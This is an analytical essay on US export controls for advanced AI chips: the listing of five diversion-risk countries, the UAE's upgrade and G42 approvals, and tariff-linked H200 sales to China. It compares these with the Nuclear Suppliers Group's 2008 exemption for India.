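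That advantage may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that the president has talked about restricting the data centres American companies run abroad, though it is unclear whether any policy will follow.

The other new control applies worldwide to data centres that rent computing power to companies from Macau or D:5 countries. Its threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). American operators get no exemption from this control, but data centres that only run recommendation systems for shops or social media can get one.

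A country's class also affects which chips its engineers can have made. Foundries, the plants that make chips for other firms, now have fewer ways to show that a design from one of the five countries falls outside the controls. Holland & Knight add that designers with headquarters in Israel cannot obtain "authorized" status, because Israel belongs to neither of the favoured country groups. Unless such a designer already has a separate approval, its business suffers immediately. Few people in Washington would consider Israel as great a diversion risk as the five listed countries, which suggests that the groups are too crude to classify even friendly countries well.

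### Getting on the list and getting off

The Secretary of Commerce can add a country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, neither of whom has a veto. As BIS describes this power, Commerce does not have to wait for a set number of seizures or volume of unexplained imports.

BIS has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It threatens them with new licence requirements, a lower status in the US export control system, action against individual companies and restrictions on imports. The import restrictions extend well beyond chips, so a government that is slow to inspect data centres could see the US restrict its furniture or steel exports.

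How a country gets off the list is less clear. Katten and National Law Review both go through the licensing policy for the five countries, but neither mentions a test for removal or a date for review. BIS can always amend the rule, and the licensing criteria suggest that better export controls and closer cooperation might persuade it to. But the criteria don't specify how much improvement is enough, which a government would want to know before paying for more customs inspectors.

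A company that BIS rules against can contest the decision in ways a country cannot. If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the applicant, give reasons as far as secrecy allows, and wait 20 days for a reply. The applicant can then appeal to a senior Commerce official. Even a foreign company on the Entity List can petition for removal, and a committee of several departments must vote on its case. BIS lists countries by regulation, and Commerce's appeal procedure does not cover the making of regulations.

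The five governments had four days' notice before the new requirements took effect, unless American diplomats warned them privately. Like anyone else, they can send written comments until 19 January 2027, but the requirements apply in the meantime. BIS does not have to hold a hearing and has published no standard for what counts as too much risk. Unlike the non-members turned down under the ozone treaty in 1993, which could ratify it, Indonesia has no such treaty to ratify.

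At least two of the five had already begun to police the trade themselves. In April 2025, Singapore warned companies against using the city to evade other countries' chip controls. It also charged three men with fraud after suspicions that Nvidia chips had gone on to Malaysia, WorldECR reported. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's strategic trade controller issued a directive, effective immediately, on permits for advanced AI chips. False declarations and attempts to get round the permits can lead to prosecution (Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, 2025). About a week before the American rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

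BIS may have thought these measures too weak, or it may have had evidence that chips were getting through anyway. Either would be a legitimate reason to list the two countries. But without a published assessment, Malaysia can't tell whether to write more rules or enforce the ones it has, and Thailand can't tell whether copying Malaysia would help.

### Commerce, the Treasury and the White House

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. This is unusual, because an agency normally takes credit for its own regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the phrase as a sign that departments had disagreed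 over whether to issue the rule. That seems the most natural reading, especially since the Treasury is not one of the departments that normally review chip licences.

Part of the disagreement may have been legal. According to Fedasiuk, Commerce considered controlling the supply of computing power as early as the mid-2000s, until its lawyers concluded that it lacked the authority. BIS later advised companies that providing computing capacity was outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it the authority. Congress has not passed the bill, but BIS claims much of that authority in the November rule anyway. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 act covers the rule's control on remote access. The licence requirement for the five countries has a firmer legal basis because it applies to physical shipments.

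The departments may also have disagreed over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys chips from Nvidia. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned days before the rule came out, amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed. It also says the US government had reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a special entity list.

The spying allegation, even if true, would not show that Megaspeed diverted any chips or that Huang did anything wrong. Some officials' reported wish to list the company is not a finding against it either. If the report is accurate, critics could fairly ask Commerce why the government had not listed the company, since Commerce chairs the committee that decides. But the other departments on that committee also vote, so the delay would not prove that Commerce had protected the company.

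Fedasiuk thinks the Huang affair made the government much more willing to act. If he is right, a scandal at an American company helped determine when five countries lost licence-free access to chips. The risk in those countries may have been just as serious a year earlier. A certifier that waits for a scandal before acting will treat similar cases differently depending on whether one has occurred.

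This division makes it hard for an outside state to know whom to convince. A government could spend a year showing Commerce's export control officers that its customs service had improved, then find that people at the Treasury had written the rule. Members of a treaty body also disagree, but they do so in a meeting that the applicant can at least identify.

### The case for leaving it to one exporter

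The strongest argument for the American system is that BIS has more information than the ozone committee, which had only the figures that applicants sent in. BIS can draw on American intelligence agencies, criminal investigations and the sales records of the companies that design the chips. The White House, for example, could name Thailand as the country where a Chinese company had trained a particular model, which Thailand's own trade statistics probably would not have revealed. Monthly reports on American-owned data centres will add a regular count of what enters the five countries. Few governments would share this kind of material with a committee that included China.

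When the evidence against a government is secret, that government cannot answer it. If an agency has confused two companies with similar names, the government that could point out the mistake may never hear of it. Washington could reduce this problem by showing each listed government a summary of the case against it, as allies often do with intelligence, and may already have done so in private.

BIS can also punish violators. Smugglers face prison if prosecutors can reach them, and companies out of reach can lose access to American technology. Bodies that only audit states have no such power. ICAO, for example, relies on national governments to act when it finds a serious safety problem, whereas BIS can stop the next shipment itself.

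A single exporting country can also act faster than a treaty body when its departments agree or someone senior overrules them. The ozone treaty's members took 359 days to complete one round of decisions on outside states, while BIS put five countries under a licence requirement four days after announcing it. If smugglers move to the Philippines next month, the Secretary of Commerce can extend the requirement to the Philippines without waiting for an annual assembly. But BIS can also be slow. It abandoned its January 2025 rule two days before most companies had to comply, then took a year and a half to replace it.

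The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can reverse its own rules within months. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. In November, after the United States and China had reached a trade truce, it suspended that extension for a year (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). A state or company planning a data centre that will run for a decade has to allow for rules that can change twice in a few months.

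In its November rule, BIS maintains that a 2023 control on chips supplied "for an entity" from China had always covered data centres whose main remote user was Chinese. It invites companies that read the control more narrowly to report their own violations. The toaster article describes the industry's surprise with heavy sarcasm, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. That May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had told bona fide data-centre operators that, "until further notice", its latest guidance did not require them to stop using their chips.

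Operators that already serve such customers above the new threshold now have 90 days to get a licence. The regulations also give BIS up to 90 days to decide, so an operator that applied on the first day could wait the whole period for an answer. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what happens to an applicant still waiting when the period ends.

BIS cannot do much of this work without the governments it has listed. It needs Singapore's police to search offices there, because American agents cannot. Malaysian customs officers see which crates leave the port, and the Malaysian government will hold the new disclosures about chips and power. BIS has given these governments a reason to help by counting cooperation in a country's favour when it reviews licences, but they would have a much stronger reason if they knew how much help would get them off the list.

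## Chip access for the United Arab Emirates and China, and what was given in return

In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to a more favourable status and published its reasons, though it has not told Malaysia or Thailand what would get them off its list. Buyers in the UAE had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023. The Emirati government and ten named companies can now receive the chips without a licence. Some of BIS's reasons concern how well the UAE guards technology, while others concern a war, trade and more than $1 trillion of investment.

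China received a narrower opening in January 2026, when BIS agreed to consider licences for some older chips. The US government takes a 25 per cent cut of those sales.

### The framework of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the Emirati president attended the unveiling of a planned data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives its size as 10 square miles and its eventual capacity as 5 gigawatts, starting with 1 gigawatt. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and operate it with American partners.

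The UAE promised strict measures against diversion and agreed to work with the United States on customer checks. The two governments also reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. This restriction is a real safeguard if it holds, because an American operator would control who logs in and would answer to American courts.

Both governments made commitments on investment. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), Washington agreed to help make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. "Payment" may be too strong a word for the UAE's pledge to invest there, because a fund that expects to profit from an American data centre gives up little by building one. Either way, the investment does not affect whether the chips stay in Abu Dhabi.

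Neither announcement specified the number of chips, a security standard or a penalty for breaking the terms. A working group was to sort out the implementation, starting within 30 days.

Semafor reports that earlier administrations refused this kind of access, despite years of lobbying by Abu Dhabi, because they feared the technology would leak to China. G42 was a particular worry because of its Chinese suppliers and investments. The company said in 2023 and 2024 that it was giving these up. In April 2024 it also accepted rules on cybersecurity and export controls as part of a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. G42 was therefore already changing its practices a year before the framework, under pressure from an earlier administration.

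### The approvals of November 2025

The first large approvals went to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department announced the approvals on 19 November (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

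This approval for a single company probably exceeded what the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed its whole country without a security agreement, because a GB300 does the work of at least two of the chips on which the rule based its caps. But it was small compared with the planned campus, whose first 500 megawatts the embassy expects to come online in 2026. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts, or twice that if Commerce was counting the two-processor modules that Nvidia sells under the same name.

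Commerce made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. BIS was still discussing those requirements with the companies when Commerce announced the decision. A certifier that announces an approval before settling the terms weakens its bargaining position, because the company knows that a public reversal would embarrass everyone involved.

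The announcement also contained no finding about Saudi or Emirati export controls. Commerce said the approvals would promote American dominance in AI and noted that they followed partnership agreements with the two countries. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes the sale as part of a broader policy of "Compute Diplomacy", which took shape after Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025.

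The Saudi approval came a day after Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told Trump at the White House that Saudi Arabia would raise its planned American investments from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The timing suggests that one may have been given in return for the other, but governments save announcements for state visits, so the two could have coincided without being linked.

The Emirati ambassador did not confirm until May 2026, about six months after the approval, that the first batch of chips had arrived. The embassy's account does not include the number of chips.

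### What BIS gave the UAE in July 2026

The rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 affects much more than chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE from country groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile concerns) to A:5, the group for NATO members and other close allies. According to the BIS announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the change also ends restrictions on support for Emirati drone programmes.

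BIS gave its reasons in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register. A chip certifier has to judge whether the chips will stay with authorised users, and the table separates the reasons that help with this from those that don't.

| Bears on compliance | Does not bear on compliance |
|---|---|
| The UAE controls trade in sensitive goods, including goods in transit | It has worked with the United States for decades against Iran and its allies |
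| BIS keeps an export control officer there and works with the Emirati authorities | It supported Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 |
| It has committed itself to effective export controls | The United States named it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 |
| The two governments have developed technology protection measures together | It is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and a logistics hub |
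| | BIS puts its investment in the United States at over $1 trillion |

The May 2025 framework, which BIS also cites, belongs in both columns because it combined security commitments with investment.

The grounds on the left are relevant but weakly supported. BIS does not say how many checks its officer has carried out, how many shipments were diverted or what the Emirati authorities did about them. It may have good figures that it keeps secret, but outside readers cannot check its claim that the system works.

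Some of the grounds on the right could bear on security indirectly. A country that helped the United States fight Iran has a strong reason to keep chips away from Iran. However, earlier administrations were worried about China, and Emirati support in a war with Iran is very little evidence about that risk. BIS also counts the country's role as a logistics hub in its favour, although busy ports are attractive to smugglers. BIS partly acknowledges this when it promises to stop procurement networks from exploiting Emirati ports.

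The investment figure is also doubtful, because BIS seems to have counted promised money as money already invested. BIS describes the UAE as a source of foreign direct investment "valued at over $1 trillion". Semafor calls the investment a pledge, and the embassy gives $1.4 trillion as the amount the UAE "has committed".

### The approved list

Countries in Country Group A:5 can normally receive advanced chips without a licence. For the UAE, BIS kept the licence requirement but made an exception for approved recipients, so access depends on the company, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains. The final recipient and every end user must be on the approved list.

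The list of approved recipients includes Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. Eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries can receive chips in the UAE. They and the government agencies can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception for sensitive goods ranging from military items to thermal cameras for guarding data centres.

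G42 and its affiliate Core42 are the only Emirati companies on the original list, and their approval covers only chips. BIS left their addresses blank, so it seems not to have tied the approval to a particular data centre. That makes it easier to move chips around the country and harder to know which building to inspect.

Controls on particular uses and users still apply after approval. G42 can receive a server without a licence, but an exporter still needs one if it knows the server will go to a prohibited military project. The November 2026 limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies belongs to the same part of the regulations, so it should apply to approved companies too.

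Another company can ask BIS to add it. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to tell the company. An ordinary licence application is allowed 90 days. The Departments of Defense and Energy can review ordinary applications, but the rule gives them no part in this decision. Leaving them out saves time but may lose expertise, since they may know more than the State Department about whether a data centre is secure.

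For the wider licence exception, BIS will consider broad criteria: national security, foreign policy, and the applicant's record and ability to comply. It has published no minimum score or list of required security measures, so a third Emirati company would have trouble working out what G42 had done to qualify.

### The deadline for G42 and Core42

The approval of the two Emirati companies expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS says that if the companies have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status.

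The deadline for becoming an American company could affect compliance, because prosecutors can more easily reach a company in the United States and its managers have more to lose there. But BIS doesn't explain in the rule what becoming an American company involves. If the company moved its headquarters to Delaware, its chips and probably its owners would remain in Abu Dhabi. In other chip rules, BIS considers a subsidiary's ultimate parent, because relocating the subsidiary doesn't change who controls it. It would be odd to apply a weaker test here.

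The condition also has commercial value to Washington, since an American G42 would bring jobs, taxes and future investment. The condition's terms could show whether security or economic gain matters more. Requiring American control of the company's systems and access for inspectors would serve security, while requiring the company only to move its registration and capital would be mainly economic.

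### The only outsider in the group

The UAE is the only country in A:5 that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US makes it easier to export certain military items*. The four regimes cover conventional arms and dual-use technology, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear goods. Members agree on which exports to control and tell each other about sales they have refused. BIS's country table has a column for each regime, and the UAE's row is empty in all four.

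Membership in the export control regimes gives BIS a second opinion on a country, because other governments have accepted that country as a partner and see something of how it behaves. A country outside the regimes can still run good export controls. But BIS relies on its own assessment of the UAE, so it should have published more evidence than it would for Japan or Norway, and it published very little.

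Saudi Arabia and Israel each share one of the UAE's apparent advantages. Saudi Arabia has promised an investment of similar size, and in November 2025 Commerce allowed Humain to buy as many chips as G42, under the same general conditions. Yet Saudi Arabia is not in A:5, and the July rule gave Humain nothing. This suggests that investment alone did not win the UAE its new status.

Israel has an even stronger claim on military grounds, since it carried out the strikes on Iran together with the United States. It is not in A:5 either, so military support alone doesn't explain the upgrade. The explanation may be the Emirati export control system, years of lobbying, or a mix of investment and military help that Saudi Arabia and Israel could not match. It is also possible that neither country asked for the same status.

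An ordinary Israeli company can usually buy advanced chips without a licence, whereas an Emirati company that is not on the list cannot. This is because Israel belongs to A:6, a less favoured group whose members are still exempt from the licence requirement for missile-concern countries. Semafor is right that no other state in the Middle East has the UAE's status, but that is truer of the whole package, including military goods and satellites, than of chips.

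### What survived in November 2026

The November 2026 rule kept the arrangement. Holland & Knight describes a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. Companies that are not preapproved can still apply for a licence, and officials review their applications with a presumption of approval.

The result is a little strange compared with the rules for the five countries, including Malaysia, that BIS put under a licence requirement that month. An American-owned company needs no licence in Malaysia, but in the UAE it needs one unless it is on the approved list. On this point BIS is stricter with a close ally than with a country that it says presents an unacceptable risk of diversion. For local companies, BIS is stricter with Malaysia, because the UAE's G42 has a licence-free route and no Malaysian company does.

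The UAE's place in A:5 gives it another advantage under the new rules on chip design. Unless BIS has made a separate exception, Emirati designers now pass the country test that keeps Israeli ones from "authorized" status. Israel has a large chip design industry and the UAE has hardly any, so the difference has no obvious security reason. BIS probably did not intend it. BIS changed the country group in July for military and political reasons, and four months later the change affected a rule about factories.

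### China: approving the buyer without approving the country

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved to case-by-case review only for exports of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips from the United States to users in China and Macau. It did not change China's country group.

The rule asks nothing of the Chinese government. It does not have to strengthen its export controls, admit inspectors or give an assurance. The exporter applies, and has to satisfy BIS on the following points:

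- The chip must stay below set limits on processing performance and memory speed, and must already be on sale in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before it leaves, though it may test a sample of the chips.
- Sales of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales to customers in the United States.
- The sale must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers.
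- The chips must not go to military or weapons users, and such users must not have remote access to them.
- The buyer must screen its customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.
- The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site.

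Only the last four deal with what happens after delivery. The laboratory checks that the seller has described the chip accurately, which would catch a stronger chip sold under a false label, but it cannot detect how a buyer in Shanghai uses a correctly labelled one.

The volume cap is cumulative. If American customers had bought a million H200s since the chip's launch, exporters could send up to 500,000 to China. The allowance stops growing once American buyers move on to newer chips. BIS expresses the limit in units in its explanation of the rule and in total processing performance in the regulation itself, but the two are equivalent for a single product.

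The cap serves a security purpose by helping to keep China's computing capacity below America's. But half of American sales could still be an enormous number of chips, especially if a few companies bought most of them.

The checks on the buyer depend heavily on the exporter, who earns money from the sale. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant certifications, but its officers need Chinese cooperation to visit a Chinese site. BIS still refuses by default when a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia or another third country, where an American inspection would probably be easier to arrange. If BIS decided purely on its ability to check, it would be more likely to favour Malaysia.

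### How a tariff becomes a share of revenue

When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, he said 25 per cent would go to the United States. BIS does not mention this payment in the January rule. The government collects it through a tariff instead.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS reviews applications to export it to China case by case only if the chips ship from the United States, where the laboratory test must also take place. If they ship directly from Taiwan, its default is to refuse. A seller who wants a realistic chance of a licence therefore has to bring the chips into the United States first.

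At that point the chips incur a 25 per cent import tariff, which Trump imposed by proclamation the day before the BIS rule took effect. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so the obvious target is chips passing through on their way to China. It also rules out the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. The laboratory then tests the chips, and the exporter ships them to China.

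If an importer declares a chip at $20,000, the duty is $5,000. If the Chinese customer then pays $25,000, the government has received 20 per cent of the final price. The tariff therefore matches the announced share only when the declared value equals the sale price. The seller can also pass some of the duty on to the Chinese buyer by raising its price.

The route through customs probably has a legal purpose. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. An import tariff avoids the wording of both prohibitions, although a court might look at the arrangement as a whole. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from weaker chips sold to China, a more direct arrangement that was harder to reconcile with either prohibition.

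The payment is an unrelated concession, since it does not make the chips more secure or the buyer more honest. It also gives the government a reason to approve more sales, because a refusal brings in no duty. The people who appoint the licensing officials can take that money into account, even if the officials themselves never do.

A licence does not guarantee a delivery or a payment. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese authorities had told customs agents not to let H200s in. A buyer can also wait, cancel or fail to get its own government's approval. The United States collects no tariff on a chip that never enters the country.

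### Bargain or security judgement

In defence of the Emirati deal, the administration argues that Gulf states have money and energy and will build data centres whoever supplies the chips. If the chips are American and American companies run the data centres, the US government can see who uses the chips and can cut off supplies. Refusal might send the same customers to Huawei. On this view, the investment and the security commitments are parts of one alliance and should be considered together.

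Some evidence also suggests that the UAE has done more than invest. The embassy describes a pilot system at G42 that uses cryptography to track each job running on its chips and lets American partners see whether unauthorised users have gained access. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, has praised it. If the system works, it could show who uses a chip after delivery, which shipment records cannot. But the embassy is an interested party, and an independent test would be stronger evidence than Helberg's praise. BIS does not cite the system among its grounds in July, although it would have been one of the strongest.

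BIS kept the chip licence requirement, left out state-owned companies and gave G42 only a temporary approval. These limits are the best evidence that it made a security judgement, because a government that was simply selling access would have had little reason to impose them.

Both governments seem comfortable presenting the upgrade as a reward. Critics can point to BIS's announcement, which mentions the military partnership first and puts the approval of chips for Emirati companies in the same paragraph as a renewed promise to match the chips with investment in American AI infrastructure. The embassy quotes BIS's military reasons for the upgrade but leaves out the commitment against diversion.

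The treatment of MGX is harder to defend. MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company that the UAE is using, according to the embassy, to deploy "strategic capital" in AI. MGX is not on the July list, but BIS says in the rule that it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving the company. BIS gives no compliance reason for singling out MGX, which may have excellent security but publicly stands out for its money.

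The New York Times reported in September 2025 that, while the chip negotiations were under way, MGX used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by the Trump family, for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other, and the White House denied a conflict of interest. The overlap is still a good reason for someone other than the White House to examine the chip decision.

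Motives are hard to prove, so how the arrangement works in practice would be better evidence. If access rests on a security judgement, the UAE should keep it even if it invests only half of what it promised, provided it guards every chip perfectly. G42 should lose access if it lets a barred company in, even if the UAE has invested everything it promised and American data-centre projects would suffer. Neither case has been publicly tested. It would also help to know whether BIS would approve a poorer country with the same controls and no money to invest.

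On the evidence so far, the Emirati decision looks like a bargain with security conditions attached. The conditions are probably real, but BIS cites investment and military support as reasons for the decision, so neither can be dismissed as a coincidence. The Chinese case is simpler because the president announced the permission and the payment together.

### A price for everyone, and a check by Congress

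In March 2026 reports described a draft rule that would have required other countries to invest in the United States before making large chip purchases, turning something like the Emirati arrangement into general policy. This would have been bad for poor countries, which cannot afford to build data centres in the United States to get chips at home. It would also have been more open than a private negotiation, because every government would have known the terms. Holland & Knight's account of the November rule contains no such condition, so it appears to have been left out of the policy that replaced the Diffusion Rule, though the UAE's own investment commitments remain.

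The proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review advanced chip exports to China and a few other adversaries before they go ahead, much as it reviews arms sales. The administration would notify Congress of a licence, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill by a large majority in January 2026.

This check would be limited because a president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. Because the bill is aimed at adversaries, it also would not have given Congress the same power over the chips for G42 or Humain.

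The notification might be its more useful part. Before the chips left, Congress would learn who the buyer was, how many chips it wanted and what the administration had concluded about it. Congress could then ask why one buyer had passed and another had failed, without having to win a vote first.

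## The 2008 nuclear trade waiver for India: an exemption by consensus

BIS could upgrade the UAE without any other government's agreement. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, which should protect it better against favouritism, because any member can block a favour to another member's partner. In 2008, the United States asked the group to exempt India from its main rule. At least six of the 45 members openly resisted the American draft, and a first meeting in August ended without agreement. Two weeks later, all 45 agreed to the exemption.

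### The rule that India did not meet

Seven governments founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device built with Canadian and American imports meant for peaceful use. The group now has 48 members, all of them governments that can supply nuclear goods. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) contains the group's own account of how it works. The group has no secretariat or general budget, so Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the documents. Members adopt guidelines by consensus. These are not legally binding, but members apply them through national law, and each government decides on its own export licences.

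In 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on a common condition for exports. A state that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities before it can buy reactors, fuel or the equipment for making them. Safeguards are the inspections, records and remote monitoring the agency uses to check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons. The treaty's members endorsed the condition in 1995, so it had support well beyond the exporters.

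India had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested weapons again in 1998. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that exploded a device before 1967, so the suppliers' rule applied to India even though it had the bomb. To comply, India would have had to open its weapons plants to inspectors, which no Indian government was going to do. Unlike Colombia, which had claimed to meet the ozone treaty's standard, India wanted the suppliers to replace their standard with one it could meet.

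### Three years of preparation, two weeks of argument

The plan began with a joint statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh on 18 July 2005. Bush wanted closer ties with a rising Asian power, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*. He promised to work to end the trade restrictions, and Singh promised to separate India's civil nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civil plants under safeguards.

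In March 2006 Singh said that India would place 14 power reactors under safeguards. Eight others would stay outside, as would two fast breeder reactors, which produce more bomb-usable material than they consume. That December the US Congress passed the Hyde Act, which allowed nuclear trade with India on the condition that India did not conduct another nuclear test. The two governments agreed on the terms of trade between them in July 2007.

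The next step was a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The communist parties that kept Singh's coalition in power objected to the draft, but he sent it to the agency anyway and survived a confidence vote on 22 July 2008 by 275 to 256. A week before the vote, Pakistan had complained that the IAEA's board was about to approve the agreement without knowing which plants it would cover. India then circulated a list of plants, and the board's 35 member states approved the agreement by consensus on 1 August.

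Five days later the United States sent the suppliers a draft exemption with no conditions, as India had asked. The members met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August and proposed more than fifty amendments. Some wanted trade to end if India tested another weapon. Others wanted periodic reviews of India's conduct, or a ban on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can make both reactor fuel and bomb material. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance, according to *US Arm Twisting Wins India a Nuclear Waiver*.

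The group met again on 4 September. The next day Pranab Mukherjee, India's external affairs minister, offered reassurance without accepting a condition. His *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) repeated that India would keep to its voluntary moratorium on testing, would not use nuclear weapons first and would not spread enrichment technology. Varadarajan (2008), in *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation*, quotes a European diplomat who called it the turning point.

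Varadarajan, who reported from Vienna, writes that small committees drafted wording and American diplomats took it to the Indians, who accepted, changed or rejected it. India approved a final draft shortly before 11.30 on Friday night. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were still objecting, and the Chinese delegates said they needed clearance from Beijing.

An Indian official told Varadarajan that the four were a problem as a group, but that none of them "wanted to be the last man standing". Washington and Delhi therefore pressed each government separately. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, lobbied foreign officials by phone. Lewis (2008), an arms control scholar, wrote that China apparently dropped its opposition only after Bush appealed directly to President Hu Jintao. A European diplomat complained of pressure "at the highest levels".

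Accounts differ on who gave way last. Varadarajan's Indian source named New Zealand, but according to Pacific Forum (2019), Austria and Ireland were still holding out after New Zealand had accepted the text. The group adopted the exemption on 6 September. One diplomat told Reuters that nobody clapped, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*.

### What India promised

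The Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver, published as *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), lets members sell nuclear goods to India for peaceful use in civil plants under safeguards. The members based it on seven commitments India had made voluntarily, some much easier to check than others.

| India's commitment | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Separate civil from military plants and declare the civil ones | Whether India filed a declaration, though India alone decided what went into it |
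| Accept IAEA safeguards at the civil plants | IAEA inspectors could verify this directly |
| Sign an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA wider powers to investigate | Whether India signed, though the powers would not reach its military plants |
| Keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lack it | Very little without intelligence, since no inspector covered it |
| Run an effective export control system | The laws, but not easily how well India enforced them |
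| Match its control lists to the group's and follow the group's guidelines | The lists, though the group does not verify other states' pledges to follow its guidelines |
| Continue its moratorium on testing and work towards a treaty against producing bomb material | Whether it tested, since earthquake sensors would probably detect an explosion |

India could choose which plants to place under IAEA safeguards. The *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) covers a plant once India notifies the agency "on the basis of its sole determination". Removing a plant is harder, because India and the agency would first have to agree that it no longer held usable nuclear material, according to an IAEA source who spoke to the Arms Control Association.

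The preamble makes this less certain because it mentions "corrective measures" India may take if foreign fuel supplies fail. Indian officials suggested that safeguards would stop if supplies stopped. The IAEA source answered that a preamble creates no rights or obligations. India and the agency never published a common interpretation, so a future Indian government could revive the argument.

### What would follow a breach

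If a member thought India had broken a promise, it could call a meeting. The members could then agree on a response, such as ending supplies, under the group's general guidelines. Because they decide by consensus, one government with reactors to sell could block a joint cut-off, but the others could still stop their own exports. US law, for instance, required American trade to end after an Indian test unless the president intervened.

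The objecting states tried to strengthen this with statements at the meeting. New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. Ireland also recorded its understanding that no member currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology. These statements went into the group's internal records but not into the waiver.

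Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, wanted enrichment industries of their own and did not want the group to treat limits on the technology as a non-proliferation measure. At their request, the members adopted the waiver "without prejudice to national positions". Indian officials told Varadarajan that this phrase also weakened the link between India's promises and the exemption.

The members reached consensus partly by choosing words that each side could read in its own way. *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) announced that India could resume full civil nuclear cooperation with the world. The Arms Control Association concluded from the national statements that suppliers should not engage in full trade with India. Lewis wrote that one of the parties had to be wrong about what would follow a violation.

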